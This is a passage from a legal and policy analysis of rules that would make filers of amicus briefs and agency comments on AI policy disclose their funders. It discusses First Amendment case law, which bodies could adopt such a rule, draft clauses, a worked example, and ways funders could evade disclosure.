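OSHA's questions were narrower than Rule 37.6 in one way and broader in another. A trade association did not have to disclose who had paid for its comment, as long as it disclosed who had funded the studies it submitted. But OSHA also asked about a researcher's other paid work and whether a company had a chance to review a study before publication. Similar questions in *Bruen* might have revealed the NRA's long support for scholars whom the amici cited.

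Even so, a group of senators led by Lamar Alexander, a Republican, objected that autumn. They feared that OSHA would use the answers to prejudge comments and that the request would deter people from commenting. The first fear is the merits argument again, which is weaker here because OSHA was asking about scientific evidence, not legal reasoning. The second deserves more weight, since a company might withhold a useful study if it expected officials to distrust it. OSHA's promise to consider all the material answered part of that worry, but officials could still discount a study after reading it.

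It is unclear how many commenters complied. A count of the disclosures in the docket would be hard to interpret, because a commenter who disclosed nothing might have declined to answer, not known who funded a study, or submitted no research. OSHA could have reduced this confusion by asking everyone to tick "no research submitted", "funding unknown" or "funding disclosed", which would have shown who declined to answer while keeping disclosure voluntary.

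OSHA completed the silica rule in 2016, and a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenges to it the following year. So the disclosure request did not prevent the agency from finishing the rule, but this is little evidence about whether the answers improved it.

### Bills to make the answers compulsory

Some Democrats in Congress want to make answering questions like OSHA's a legal duty. The best-known bill is the Stop Corporate Capture Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in 2021 and again in 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in 2024. The bill would require people who submit research in a rulemaking to disclose who funded it and any related conflicts of interest. Congress has not enacted it.

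On an AI docket, such a law would be most useful when a think tank submits research that an AI developer or a safety philanthropist funded. But it might not reveal who paid for a comment containing only arguments, or for a campaign to make a position look popular.

The bill would also create an office to represent the public in rulemaking, punish companies that knowingly submit false information, and restore the courts' former practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. A member of Congress who wanted research funding disclosed might vote against the bill because of these other provisions, so its failure so far is weak evidence that Congress opposes disclosure itself. Warren's broader Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act of 2018, which also dealt with conflicts of interest in research submitted to agencies, is weak evidence for the same reason.

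Opponents probably care less than a drafter might hope about whether a disclosure rule is voluntary or compulsory. OSHA asked only about research and did not require an answer, yet critics still objected that disclosure would bias officials and deter commenters. By making the request voluntary, OSHA also gave up the chance of a complete record. A narrow compulsory question would face the same objections, but it would at least produce answers that officials could compare. The FCC's experience suggests publishing the question's exact wording at the start, so that people argue about that question and not about donor lists.

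## Meeting the constitutional test and finding the authority

A rule that made filers on AI policy name the people who paid for a particular brief or comment would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A rule that made them name their large general donors would be in serious doubt, and one that made them list all their members would almost certainly fail. A challenger would rely on the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to speak and to petition the government, and which courts read as also protecting the freedom to join with others in doing so.

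A rule also needs an author with the legal power to adopt it, and courts, agencies, Congress and the states each control different filings.

### Suing before anyone enforces the rule

A filer could probably sue before facing any penalty for leaving its funders out. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, a religious nonprofit, in 2023 for personal information about its donors. First Choice runs five pregnancy centres and does not provide abortions. McDonnell writes in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that the attorney general wanted to find out whether the centres had misled donors about not providing abortions, although he had received no public complaints about First Choice. McDonnell works for Americans United for Life, which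 filed a brief supporting First Choice.

Two lower courts refused to let the group's First Amendment claim go ahead, mainly because no court had yet ordered the group to hand over its donors' names. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices reasoned that the demand itself discouraged people from giving, and that this injury was enough for the group to sue. The attorney general's later promise to keep the names confidential did not cure the injury, and neither did the subpoena's exemption for donors who gave through one particular website.

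In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue, not that the subpoena was unconstitutional, and sent the case back to the appeals court. If an agency adopted a funder disclosure rule for comments on AI policy, a think tank could therefore use *First Choice* to get into court early, perhaps with statements from a few donors who would stop giving, but it would need other cases to win.

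### The burden on donors and members

The most important of those is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The NAACP supported racial integration in Alabama, and the state's attorney general, who was trying to force the group out, demanded its members' names and addresses. The NAACP showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence when their names had come out before, and Alabama did not dispute this. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not have the list, because disclosure would drive members away and Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify that.

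The decision is strong authority against listing the ordinary members of an unpopular group. It is weaker authority against naming a company that paid for a comment, because the company chose to fund a public argument and may face nothing worse than criticism. But some payers are vulnerable, such as an engineer at an AI developer who could lose their job for giving $500 towards a safety group's comment.

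Donors also have more recent reasons for caution. Smith's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* describes how, in 2008, a group called Accountable America used public election records to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors and threaten to publish their names if they kept giving. The letters show that opponents will use disclosure records to frighten donors, but they don't show how many donors stopped giving.

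### What the government gains

The government would answer that officials need to know who is trying to persuade them. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Prosecutors had charged several people and a Texas corporation, the National Farm Committee, with failing to report money they had raised or spent to influence laws on farm prices. Some of the money had allegedly paid for a campaign urging people to write to Congress, much as organisers now recruit people to send comments to agencies.

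Chief Justice Warren upheld the reporting law, writing that Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Without that information, special interests could drown out the public while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal".

The Court first narrowed the law to cover only people who raised money and had a main purpose of influencing legislation through direct communication with Congress. Two dissenting justices thought the Court had practically rewritten the law to save it, and that the original wording could trap people who had merely exercised their rights. A funder rule with clear definitions would avoid that dispute.

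*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) supports disclosure, although its main holding, as Justia summarises it, is that limits on independent political spending by corporations and unions violate the First Amendment. Eight of the nine justices upheld the same law's disclosure requirements for election broadcasts, reasoning that voters who know who is speaking can give each message its proper weight. They also cited *Harriss* to show that Congress may make lobbyists disclose their activities even though it cannot ban lobbying.

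The closest case to AI submissions comes from the federal appeals court in Washington. The National Association of Manufacturers had more than 11,000 member companies and kept its membership list confidential. It challenged the lobbying provision that requires disclosure of the organisations that help pay for a group's lobbying and actively take part in it. Hundreds of its members paid enough to meet the provision's contribution threshold.

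Garland (2009), in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor*, upheld the provision and found a compelling public interest in knowing the constituencies behind "legislative or regulatory proposals". The association had demanded studies or statistics showing the provision was necessary. Garland replied that Congress had made a value judgment in favour of open government, which does not depend on such evidence. This is a useful answer to people who oppose a funder rule because nobody has counted the hidden payments.

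None of these three cases involved a comment on a public docket or an amicus brief. Their reasoning extends easily to comments, since the officials who write rules face much the same pressures as legislators, but it is harder to extend to briefs. In its 2024 comment on the appeals courts' draft, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the public has no compelling interest in knowing who paid for a brief, because a brief is only as good as its legal analysis. This merits argument is weaker for briefs that contain factual claims.

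### How closely the rule must fit its purpose

A disclosure rule fails the constitutional test if it collects far more names than its purpose requires, even when that purpose is important. In the Supreme Court case *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), two charities challenged a California requirement that charities raising money in the state give the attorney general the tax return schedule that names their large donors. California wanted the names to investigate fraud.

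About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, but the trial judge could not find "a single, concrete instance" in which having donors' names in advance had helped an investigation. The state could have requested the names once it suspected a particular charity, but its officials had never considered doing that instead. Nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor schedules had also appeared on the attorney general's public website by mistake.

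The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities. It applied exacting scrutiny, under which the government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. A heavier burden on First Amendment rights requires a stronger interest. The Court also required the rule to be narrowly tailored. The government need not choose the least restrictive option, but it must show why it needs the information given the less intrusive alternatives.

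An agency that wanted funders' names would therefore have to explain what its officials would do with them, and why it could not wait and ask only the commenters whose data it planned to use. One good reason not to wait is that other commenters need the names while the docket is open so that they can respond. An agency that wanted the names on file only for convenience would be in the same position as California.

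The justices did not settle which test applies. Chief Justice Roberts and two others would apply exacting scrutiny to every disclosure requirement. Justice Thomas would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the choice open because California's rule failed both tests. The three dissenters would have required narrow tailoring only if the challengers had first proved a serious burden.

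Six justices thus agreed that a disclosure rule must at least be narrowly tailored, and a drafter should plan for that. The Court did not adopt strict scrutiny, which also requires a compelling interest, although the Washington Legal Foundation cited *Bonta* as requiring one. The choice of test may not matter much for lobbying, because Garland found that the lobbying provision passed even strict scrutiny. But he wrote 12 years before *Bonta*, and a court today might demand more evidence that a narrower rule would not work.

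*Bonta* also shows that opponents of donor disclosure include groups that usually disagree on AI policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers filed briefs supporting the charities. Public Citizen and the Campaign Legal Center supported California.

### Who has to prove harm

The Supreme Court explained in *Bonta* that if a rule is narrowly tailored to its purpose, people who want it struck down entirely may have to show that donors to a substantial number of organisations would face harassment. California's rule was not narrowly tailored, so the risk of deterring donors was enough to strike it down.

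Even if a rule is valid in general, a group can win an exemption if it shows a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its contributors to threats, harassment or reprisals. The Socialist Workers Party did so in 1982 with evidence of hate mail, gunfire at an office and the dismissal of 22 members from their jobs.

The manufacturers' association did not come close to meeting the standard. Its general counsel predicted boycotts, lawsuits and mob violence, and cited five newspaper articles and a court case, none of which mentioned the association. The association already named more than 250 members on its website, and could not point to any harm they had suffered as a result.

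An AI trade association that publishes its membership would have the same difficulty. A small campaign group with a file of threatening messages would have a much better claim, whether it supported or criticised the industry.

### Naming those who paid for one filing

This version fits its purpose best because it shows officials who paid for the submission they are reading and leaves out people who support the organisation for other reasons. In *Harriss* and the manufacturers' case, judges upheld much the same disclosure requirement for lobbying money. A minimum reportable amount, like the $100 in the appeals courts' amendment, would further strengthen the case for the rule.

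The most serious objection is that naming a member who paid also reveals membership, which the Court protected in *NAACP*. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the 12-month period in the appeals courts' new-member clause could have been shorter. A shorter period would expose fewer members but would also make it easier for a funder to join just in time to pay for a brief.

The manufacturers' case is the best reply, because in it Garland allowed Congress to require an association to name members. But those members had paid for the lobbying and also helped to run it. Courts have not settled whether a rule can require the name of a member who only paid for a filing.

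The manufacturers suggested that Congress apply the provision only to groups that had registered as lobbyists within the past two or three years. Garland answered that this would burden "new voices more heavily than established ones" and might be unlawful discrimination. A challenger could raise the same objection to a revived new-member clause, since it names new members but not old ones. A rule covering all members who paid above a certain amount would avoid that objection, though it would expose more people.

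### Naming large general donors

The best argument for this version is still that a group's main donors may influence its filings even if they earmark no money for them. *Citizens United* offers some support because the election disclosure law the Court upheld could cover people who gave a group $1,000 or more without earmarking it for a broadcast. But groups could shorten the list of disclosed donors by paying for broadcasts from a separate account, and courts have long allowed more disclosure in elections than elsewhere.

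*Bonta* is the main obstacle. Someone who gives $10,000 to a digital rights group because of its work on police surveillance may have no view on AI and copyright. An official would learn almost nothing about the group's copyright comment from that donor's name. A court would also ask why the agency had not limited its question to earmarked money. In *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023), the federal appeals court in Denver ruled against a state election law partly because the law gave groups no clear way to limit disclosure to earmarked donations.

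The government could try to distinguish *Bonta*. California hardly used the names it collected, whereas an agency that published donors' names would be informing everyone who reads a comment. But publication also exposes donors to far more people, which helps the challenger.

A high threshold would make this version easier to defend, and so would a limit like the one in the rejected 25% test, which covered only parties to the case. A regulator's disclosure rule might similarly cover only donors that the proposed regulation would affect directly by regulating them. That would reveal fewer names, but they would mostly be backers of groups that agree with industry, and those groups could call it viewpoint discrimination. A threshold that applied equally to companies and philanthropists would be fairer, though it would reveal more names. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a requirement outside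 elections.

### Naming every member

An association's claim to be heard rests partly on the people or companies it represents, which is some reason to want their names. The European Union already requires associations on its lobbying register to list their members. Listing members would be a slight burden for a trade association of eight large AI companies.

A rule for all organisations would be harder to defend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation would have to give the government more than 33,000 names before it could comment on a copyright rule, and few of those names would help an official judge the comment. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad demand by Arkansas that teachers list every organisation they belonged to or supported. The state had a legitimate interest in whether its teachers were fit to teach, but many of those ties were irrelevant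 to their fitness.

Only a version for companies in trade associations has a realistic chance, and even that is uncertain because courts have not decided how far a company's membership deserves the same protection as a person's. Garland accepted that the manufacturers and their corporate members had substantial First Amendment interests, but upheld a provision that required naming only the active members. A rule could avoid the problem by requiring an association to give the number and type of its members, which is often what readers most need to know.

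### Whether courts have more freedom than agencies

A court has more control over amicus briefs than an agency has over comments. Nobody has a constitutional right to file an amicus brief, and a trial judge can refuse one. An agency that proposes a rule must usually accept comments from anyone. If the agency rejected a comment because the filer had not named a funder, a court might overturn the rule because the agency had ignored relevant evidence.

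The constitutional difference is smaller. The First Amendment protects the right to petition, but the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that it does not require officials to listen. Their duty to consider comments comes from statute, so a commenter has little more constitutional right to an official's attention than an amicus has to a judge's.

The conditions courts can impose are also limited. The government generally may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have withheld. A court could hardly have required the NAACP to hand over its membership list as a condition of filing a brief. The appellate rules committee evidently thought this principle applies to courts, since Eid cited *NAACP*, *Bonta* and *First Choice* when explaining why the committee had dropped the new-member clause.

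People who petition the government do not always have a right to secrecy. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a state could generally release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. But it had struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a case about a woman who had written and distributed her own. A rule that stopped private citizens from sending their own comments anonymously would therefore be harder to defend than one that applied only to organisations.

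No court appears to have decided whether Rule 37.6 is constitutional. The Supreme Court would make the final decision on any challenge to its own rule, and a lawyer who appears there regularly has little reason to bring one.

### Who could adopt a rule

| Body | Filings it could cover | How it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Briefs in the Supreme Court | The justices amend their own rules |
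| Federal rules committees | Briefs in all federal appeals courts or trial courts | They draft a national rule, which needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, then goes to Congress |
| A federal trial court | Briefs in its district | Its judges adopt a local rule by majority vote, after public notice and comment |
| A single trial judge | Briefs in one case | The judge issues an order |
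| A federal agency | Comments sent to it | It adopts a rule under its own statute, or adds a question to a notice |
| Congress | Comments to all federal agencies, and briefs in at least the lower federal courts | It passes a statute |
| A state | Filings in its own courts and agencies | It uses a court rule, an agency rule or a statute |

**Courts.** Changing the Supreme Court's Rule 37.6 would be fastest, because the Court does not have to send its own rules to Congress. A national rule for trial courts would fill the largest gap in AI cases, but it would take years, and by statute it could not alter substantive rights. A local rule would be quicker, but it must be consistent with federal statutes and national rules, and the regional judicial council can strike it down. Local Civil Rule 7(o) in the District of Columbia shows that a trial court can require the names of those who paid for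 a brief. A court that also required lists of donors or members would have no such precedent.

**Agencies.** An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and no general statute tells agencies to collect the names of commenters' funders. The FCC has a better argument than most, because its statute lets it conduct its proceedings in the way that best serves efficiency and justice. Asking who paid for a comment fits fairly well within such a power. But demanding the names of all of a group's large donors looks more like regulating the group itself, and since 2024 courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The White House science office has no general power to regulate the public, but it could add a voluntary question to its next request for information on AI.

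The Paperwork Reduction Act also normally requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before putting the same questions to ten or more people. The agency must first publish the questions for 60 days of comment, then allow another 30 days when it sends them for approval.

The regulations under the Act exempt general requests for public comment, unless commenters must give information about themselves, beyond what identifies them, before the agency will fully consider their views. An agency would therefore probably need approval for a compulsory question, but not for a voluntary one like the one OSHA put to commenters on silica. If an agency skips a required approval, it cannot penalise anyone for not answering. The General Services Administration, which runs regulations.gov, could seek approval for a single question on the shared form,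 so that each agency would not have to do so separately.

Congress has the clearest authority over comments. It could keep the Lobbying Disclosure Act's exceptions for comments and still require each commenter to name whoever paid for the comment. *Harriss* and the manufacturers' case would both support such a law. Congress could also require the names of general donors, as the AMICUS Act would have done, but putting that requirement in a statute would not cure its constitutional problems. Congress's power over amicus rules in the lower federal courts is well established, because those courts make their rules under a statute. Its power to dictate the Supreme Court's rules on briefs is less certain, and the Court's clerk has already objected to the idea.

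A state can set disclosure rules for its own courts and agencies, as Massachusetts has done for briefs and New York for lobbying, but it cannot set the rules for filing in federal court or commenting to a federal agency. State officials made the disclosure demands in *NAACP*, *Bonta* and *First Choice* and lost in the Supreme Court each time, so a state that demands more than the names of those who paid for a filing should expect a lawsuit.

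## Drafting, testing and enforcing a rule for AI submissions

Anyone drafting a funding disclosure rule for AI policy submissions has to decide which filings it covers, which funders it applies to and what counts as paying. A few words can determine whether a funder's name appears, so the drafter should test the wording on a worked example before anyone adopts the rule.

### Which filings and filers to cover

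A rule that covered only AI submissions would cause arguments about its scope. Most people would call *Bartz* an AI case, but legally it was a copyright case. An agency would have the same trouble classifying proposed rules on electricity for data centres or software in medical devices. Singling out AI would also help anyone arguing that the government was treating speech on one subject worse than speech on others. It is simpler to write the rule for all subjects and try it first on one AI docket. The agency then doesn't need to define AI, because its notice already identifies the proceeding.

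The rule should cover answers to requests for information as well as comments on proposed rules. Agencies read those answers before they have committed to an approach, so a funder's money may buy more influence at that stage. The rule should also cover attachments and later letters, or a filer could avoid disclosure by putting the paid work in an appendix.

People who write for themselves should not have to fill in a disclosure unless someone paid them to write. But a firm that uploads comments for many people, as Media Bridge did on the net neutrality docket, should have to report who is paying for the campaign.

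Small organisations are harder to deal with. The U.S. Senate's *Assessing Monetary Influence in the Courts of the United States Act* (2019), the first version of the AMICUS Act, would have covered only those who filed at least three briefs in a year, counting affiliates together. These filers would also have had to register and describe the issues they expected to write about. Senator Whitehouse dropped both the minimum and the registration from the second version, the U.S. Senate's *Assessing Monetary Influence in the Courts of the United States Act* (2021). Under that version, a club that files one brief in ten years would have the same disclosure duties as the US Chamber of Commerce.

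For a docket, a minimum amount of money is a better test of who must disclose than a minimum number of filings, because a front group may need to comment only once. A small charity that wrote its own comment without outside help would only have to tick "nothing to report".

### What replaces "party"

A rulemaking has no parties, so a drafter needs another way to give commenters a short list of names to check.

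The rule could require submitters to name any company that funds them and has a direct financial stake in the outcome. Suppose an agency proposes that developers must test their largest models before release. The developers have a stake, but so might the cloud companies that rent them computers, the firms that would sell the tests, and the developers' investors. A testing firm could gain more from the testing requirement than any single developer would lose. A small charity that misjudged whether one of its backers had a stake could face a penalty.

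The test "any company that would have to comply" is much easier to apply, but it is one-sided. If the agency were regulating how developers use copyrighted text, a think tank would have to disclose money from a developer but not from a publisher that hoped to collect licence fees.

The best solution is for the agency to list in its notice the companies, or kinds of business, that stand to gain or lose substantially, whichever side they are likely to take. An agency that has estimated the costs and benefits of a major rule already knows most of them. In a request for information, where there is no proposal yet, it could list only kinds of business. The agency will sometimes leave out someone important, and companies may lobby to stay off the list. But commenters could check their accounts against the list and know that they had done enough.

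The list should extend to each company's corporate group, founders and directors. Otherwise a founder whose wealth depends on an AI developer could avoid the stricter treatment the company would receive by paying for a comment personally. A foundation with no investments in the industry would still not appear on a list of financial stakes, however much it spent on AI policy. The list should therefore apply only to the stricter duties that amicus rules reserve for parties. The basic duty to name outside payers should apply whoever the payer is.

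AI litigation has a milder version of the same problem. Developers face similar legal questions in separate lawsuits, so a company outside one case may care about the ruling nearly as much as the defendant does. A judge could order amici to treat litigants in other pending cases on the same question as parties in their disclosures.

### Which money to count

A rule limited to earmarked money is the easiest to defend against a constitutional challenge, but the drafter still has to define earmarking. Facts that leave a written record are a better test than the donor's intent, which Rule 37.6 uses. Money should count as earmarked if the filer requested it for the filing, the donor offered it for the filing, or the donor received a right to approve the text.

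The appellate rules committee split over whether to include general support as well. Eid's May 2025 report records a five-to-four vote against the 25% test and sets out both sides' arguments. The majority pointed to the work of complying, including deciding whether a contributor fell just above or just below the 25% threshold. They also saw no significant problem to solve, and considerable opposition. The minority answered that people who would have to disclose could be expected to object, and that public trust suffers when financial ties come out later. A smaller group of members had studied the question first and voted two to one in favour of the test. The dissenter thought parties would evade it anyway.

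The objection about calculation is weak, because an organisation has to do careful arithmetic only if it has a donor near the threshold. An association with $10 million in revenue knows who gave it $3 million. Evasion is a better objection, since a party could cut its support from 30% of the budget to 24% to avoid disclosure. But the association would then have to find other money and would depend on that party a little less.

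A percentage threshold limits how many names a filer can have to disclose. At most four donors can each supply 25% of an organisation's revenue, at most ten can supply 10%, and at most 33 can supply 3%. A dollar threshold sets no such limit, so an organisation with revenue of $100 million could have almost a thousand donors above the AMICUS Act's $100,000. A percentage is therefore safer for a rule that must not collect more names than it needs. Its weakness is that a large organisation may not have to disclose a donor that a small one would, because $3 million is 30% of a $10 million association's income but only 1% of a $300 million organisation's.

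The drafter must also choose carefully which period the rule covers. The 2024 draft of Rule 29 compared a party's contributions in the 12 months before the brief with the amicus's revenue in its previous fiscal year. A group founded three months ago has no previous fiscal year, so the test does not work for the groups most likely to be fronts. The AMICUS Act has a similar gap because it counts general donations made in the previous calendar year. If a company set up and financed a group in January, the group would not have to name it as a general donor in a brief filed that June. Measuring donations and income over the 12 months before the filing avoids the problem.

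The pending Rule 29 sets a $100 minimum for disclosing earmarked money, which is too low to protect an AI company's employee who gives $500 towards a critic's comment. A $1,000 minimum would protect that employee and is still far too little to buy control of a professional submission. The rule should add together payments that a person or company makes through others, so that a company can't avoid disclosure by dividing $50,000 among fifty employees.

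### What to do about members

A drafter can exempt members, as Rule 37.6 does, or require the names of some or all members who paid. The withdrawn version of Rule 29 exempted only some members, and that exemption proved hard to word. Eid reports that a commenter on the draft noticed a problem for long-standing members who had recently let their membership lapse. The committee therefore exempted anyone who "first became a member at least 12 months earlier".

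That wording solved the problem but created a loophole. It would have exempted a company that joined an association in 2015, left a year later and rejoined in the week it paid for a brief. A drafter who revives the clause could instead exempt anyone who has been a member for at least 12 of the past 24 months.

On a docket, a simpler solution would be to require an association to name a member who paid for the comment only if that member was on the agency's list. A chip designer with billions of dollars at stake would be named, but a retired teacher who gave $2,000 to a consumer group would not.

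### Help that is not money

A regulator can ask an organisation to name any outsider who wrote part of its submission, which is easier than estimating what a company's unpaid drafting was worth. Campaigners and companies routinely exchange drafts with their allies, so the rule has to separate writing from commenting. It should cover anyone who supplied a passage that appears in the filing, but not someone who only suggested making a paragraph clearer. It should also exclude ordinary software. A campaigner who drafts a comment with Claude on a normal subscription has bought a product, and listing Anthropic as an author would be misleading.

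If an AI company lends a think tank an economist for two months, the think tank can report the economist's salary for that time as the value of the help. Computing credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models or computers, should be reported in a similar way. Suppose a university group uses $40,000 of free credits from a developer to run safety tests, and cites the results in a comment on whether testing should be compulsory. The developer has funded the evidence without sending any money, and the group can value the credits at their public price. Early access to an unreleased model has no public price, so the group should just report that it had access.

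The rule can focus on unpublished research and research produced for the proceeding, because readers have no other way to find out who funded those studies. Requiring disclosure for every cited study would be unworkable, since a long comment may cite two hundred, and mostly unnecessary, since published papers usually name their funders.

### One brief under five texts

Suppose a trade association with $10 million in annual revenue files an amicus brief in a federal appeals court. An AI company that is a party to the case pays the association $3 million a year in ordinary dues, but has no control over its board and did not help write the brief. Three others give money for this brief: a company that joined the association four months ago gives $150,000, a nonmember foundation gives $80,000, and a nonmember individual gives $60.

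The table shows whom the association would have to name if Rule 37.6 applied in this court, assuming that the AI company paid similar dues last year.

| Text | AI company, $3 million in dues | New member, $150,000 for the brief | Foundation, $80,000 for the brief | Individual, $60 for the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 37.6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pending Rule 29 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Version withdrawn in March 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
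| 2024 draft, with the 25% test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMICUS Act (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rule 37.6 produces the strangest result. The new member supplied about 65% of the earmarked money, but the judge would read only the names of the foundation and the individual, without amounts, and might suppose that those two had paid for the brief. The pending amendment removes the individual's name, whose disclosure helped nobody, but still leaves out the two largest payers.

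In the fourth row, the 25% test applies to the AI company, whose dues are 30% of the association's revenue, and the new-member clause applies to the company that joined four months ago. If the association's revenue rose above $12 million while the AI company's dues stayed the same, those dues would fall below 25% of revenue and the association would no longer have to name the AI company.

The AMICUS Act covers people the judge has no reason to know about. Up to 69 other members could each have paid more than $100,000 in dues, and the association would have to list them all, even those who opposed the brief. The Act also has no minimum for people who "contributed to the preparation" of a brief, so read literally it would cover a professor who spent an hour correcting a draft. It exempts money from ordinary commercial transactions unrelated to amicus filings. The association might argue that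 this exempts dues because they pay for conferences and newsletters, but the argument should fail because dues also pay for its legal work.

The first column would change if the AI company had given even $1 for the brief, because the association would then have had to report it under all five texts.

### The same money on an agency docket

Now suppose the agency proposes compulsory testing of large models, and the same association sends a comment opposing it. The payments are the same, and the AI company would have to comply with the testing rule. The drafter has copied each text and changed "brief" to "comment".

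The $3 million disappears from the fourth row because the 25% test applied only to parties and the docket has none. The association therefore doesn't have to mention the company that supplies 30% of its revenue. The AMICUS Act would still require the association to name the company, because none of the Act's tests depends on who the parties are. The other answers in the table stay the same, but the questions about whether a party wrote or paid for the filing no longer apply to anyone.

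Several smaller provisions also fail, two of them because a call for comments has no parties. The pending rule's control test covers only control by a party or its lawyer, and its backstop requires a party to correct an amicus's omission. The exemption for the filer's counsel becomes risky, because many comments come from public affairs firms, and a filer might claim that such a firm was acting as its counsel. The draft should limit that exemption to practising lawyers. Rule 37.6 puts the disclosure in the first footnote, but a comment typed into a web form has no footnotes. A separate field on the form would be better anyway, since officials and journalists could search it.

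An agency could restore the backstop by asking the funders, as the FCC once did with large telephone companies. It could require any company on its list that comments in its own name to identify the other commenters it has paid in the past 12 months. The AI company would then disclose its $3 million. Because most comments arrive just before the deadline, the company would need about two weeks after the docket closed to check the commenters' names against its accounts. A company could avoid the duty by not commenting, but it would then lose the chance to argue its case in its own name. The same duty should apply to foundations that comment, or it would expose only one kind of funder.

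### Two draft clauses

The first clause closely follows Rule 37.6. "Listed person" means anyone on the agency's list, or a party if the filing is a brief.

> An organisation must name any listed person who wrote part of the filing, or who paid for researching, drafting or submitting it, even if that person is a member. It must also name anyone else who gave or promised more than $1,000 for that work, except its members and its lawyers. If it has nobody to name, it must say so.

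The last sentence follows a change the appellate rules committee made in 2025. Eid explains that the committee reworded its clause so that an amicus would have to answer "one way or another". Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a filer who disclosed nothing had nothing to disclose or forgot. The committee also excluded the disclosure from the word limit, and an agency with a page limit should do the same.

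In the example, this clause would require the association to name the foundation. It would have to name the new member only if that company was on the agency's list. The $3 million would remain undisclosed.

The clause is mainly meant to stop an interested company from commenting a second time through another group. It helps a little with conflicts of interest, because an official who owns shares in a company that paid for a comment would learn of the payment. It would also help officials somewhat in weighing the comment. The public would learn least, since five groups with the same main backer would still look unrelated.

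The second clause is broader.

> An organisation must name:
> (a) anyone, including a member, who gave money, staff time, computing credits or other help worth more than $1,000 for the filing or for research produced for it;
> (b) anyone outside its staff who wrote part of the filing or had a right to approve it; and
> (c) anyone who supplied at least 25% of its income in the 12 months before the filing.
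>
> If any of these people passed on someone else's money, the organisation must ask whose it was and name that source. It may withhold a name if disclosure would probably lead to threats, harassment or reprisals, but must say that it has done so.

Here the association would have to name the AI company, the new member and the foundation, but not the individual. The clause works without the agency's list, and it applies equally to a philanthropist who supplies most of a safety group's budget and a developer that supplies most of a trade association's.

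This version serves all four purposes better. Officials could judge how far a group depends on one backer, and check their own investments against more names. A right of approval is strong evidence that a filing is really somebody else's. Readers could also see when several groups share a dominant funder. But more people would lose their privacy. Paragraph (c) is the most likely to fail in court, so the rule should provide that the rest remains in force if a judge strikes that paragraph down. The AMICUS Act has a similar provision.

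### Ways around the clauses

Instead of giving the association $150,000 for the comment, the AI company could pay for it by raising its annual dues to $3.15 million. Under the narrow clause, the association would then report nothing. Under the broader one, it would still have to name the company, because the company's dues exceed 25% of the association's income, but a company with a smaller share could avoid disclosure this way.

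Public records would seldom reveal the change, since the association's tax return does not name its payers. Some listed companies publish what they pay to trade associations, but a rise of 5% would attract no attention. Internal emails and invoices are more likely to show the link, but outsiders rarely see them. A drafter could add a presumption that any payment above a member's usual dues in the six months before a filing was meant to fund it. The association could rebut the presumption by producing a document that stated another purpose for the payment.

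A sponsor can set up an organisation with a reassuring name, join it as a member and pay for its comment. The narrow clause would require the group to name the sponsor only if the agency had listed that sponsor. The broader clause would require the group to name the sponsor as the source of at least 25% of its income. The sponsor might then send the money through five companies that each supplied 20%, and disclosure would depend on whether the group traced the money to its source.

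State incorporation papers give a new group's date of creation, and often its address and the agent who set it up, which investigators can compare with those of other groups. Eid's explanatory note on the pending amendment suggests that courts and the public might discount the views of a new group whose origins are unexplained. A community group that formed because of the proposed rule would not deserve that, so a recent creation date is only a reason to look further.

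**Ghostwriting.** The narrow clause covers a listed company that writes part of a comment. It does not clearly cover a consultant the company hires, so the drafter should add "directly or through someone else". The broader clause covers any outside author. Bay Colony's brief in *Bruen* illustrates a remaining gap. A volunteer lawyer may approach a small club with an argument ready, but by the time the brief is filed, the lawyer represents the club and is no longer an outside author. Asking who first proposed the filing would expose that arrangement, though many honest collaborations begin the same way.

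File metadata revealed the lobbyist's role in Ohio, and identical wording revealed the utility's role in Florida. Both clues are easy to remove. AI tools can now turn one set of arguments into a hundred comments with hardly a sentence in common, so searching for matching text will identify fewer ghostwriters than it used to.

**Paying through an intermediary.** Under the narrow clause, the foundation could route its $80,000 through a coordinator, and the association would name only the coordinator. Election reformers have tried to close a similar gap with the DISCLOSE Act, a bill that would stop groups from hiding the original contributor through transfers between organisations, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2026). The bill would apply to organisations that spend more than $10,000 on elections or judicial nominations, and to donors who give more than $10,000.

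A filer cannot trace money through a chain of organisations it has never dealt with, but it can ask whoever paid it to state in writing whether the money came from someone else. If the payer lies, the payer should bear the penalty, not the filer. The foundation's tax return may also list the grant to the coordinator.

### Checking what filers report

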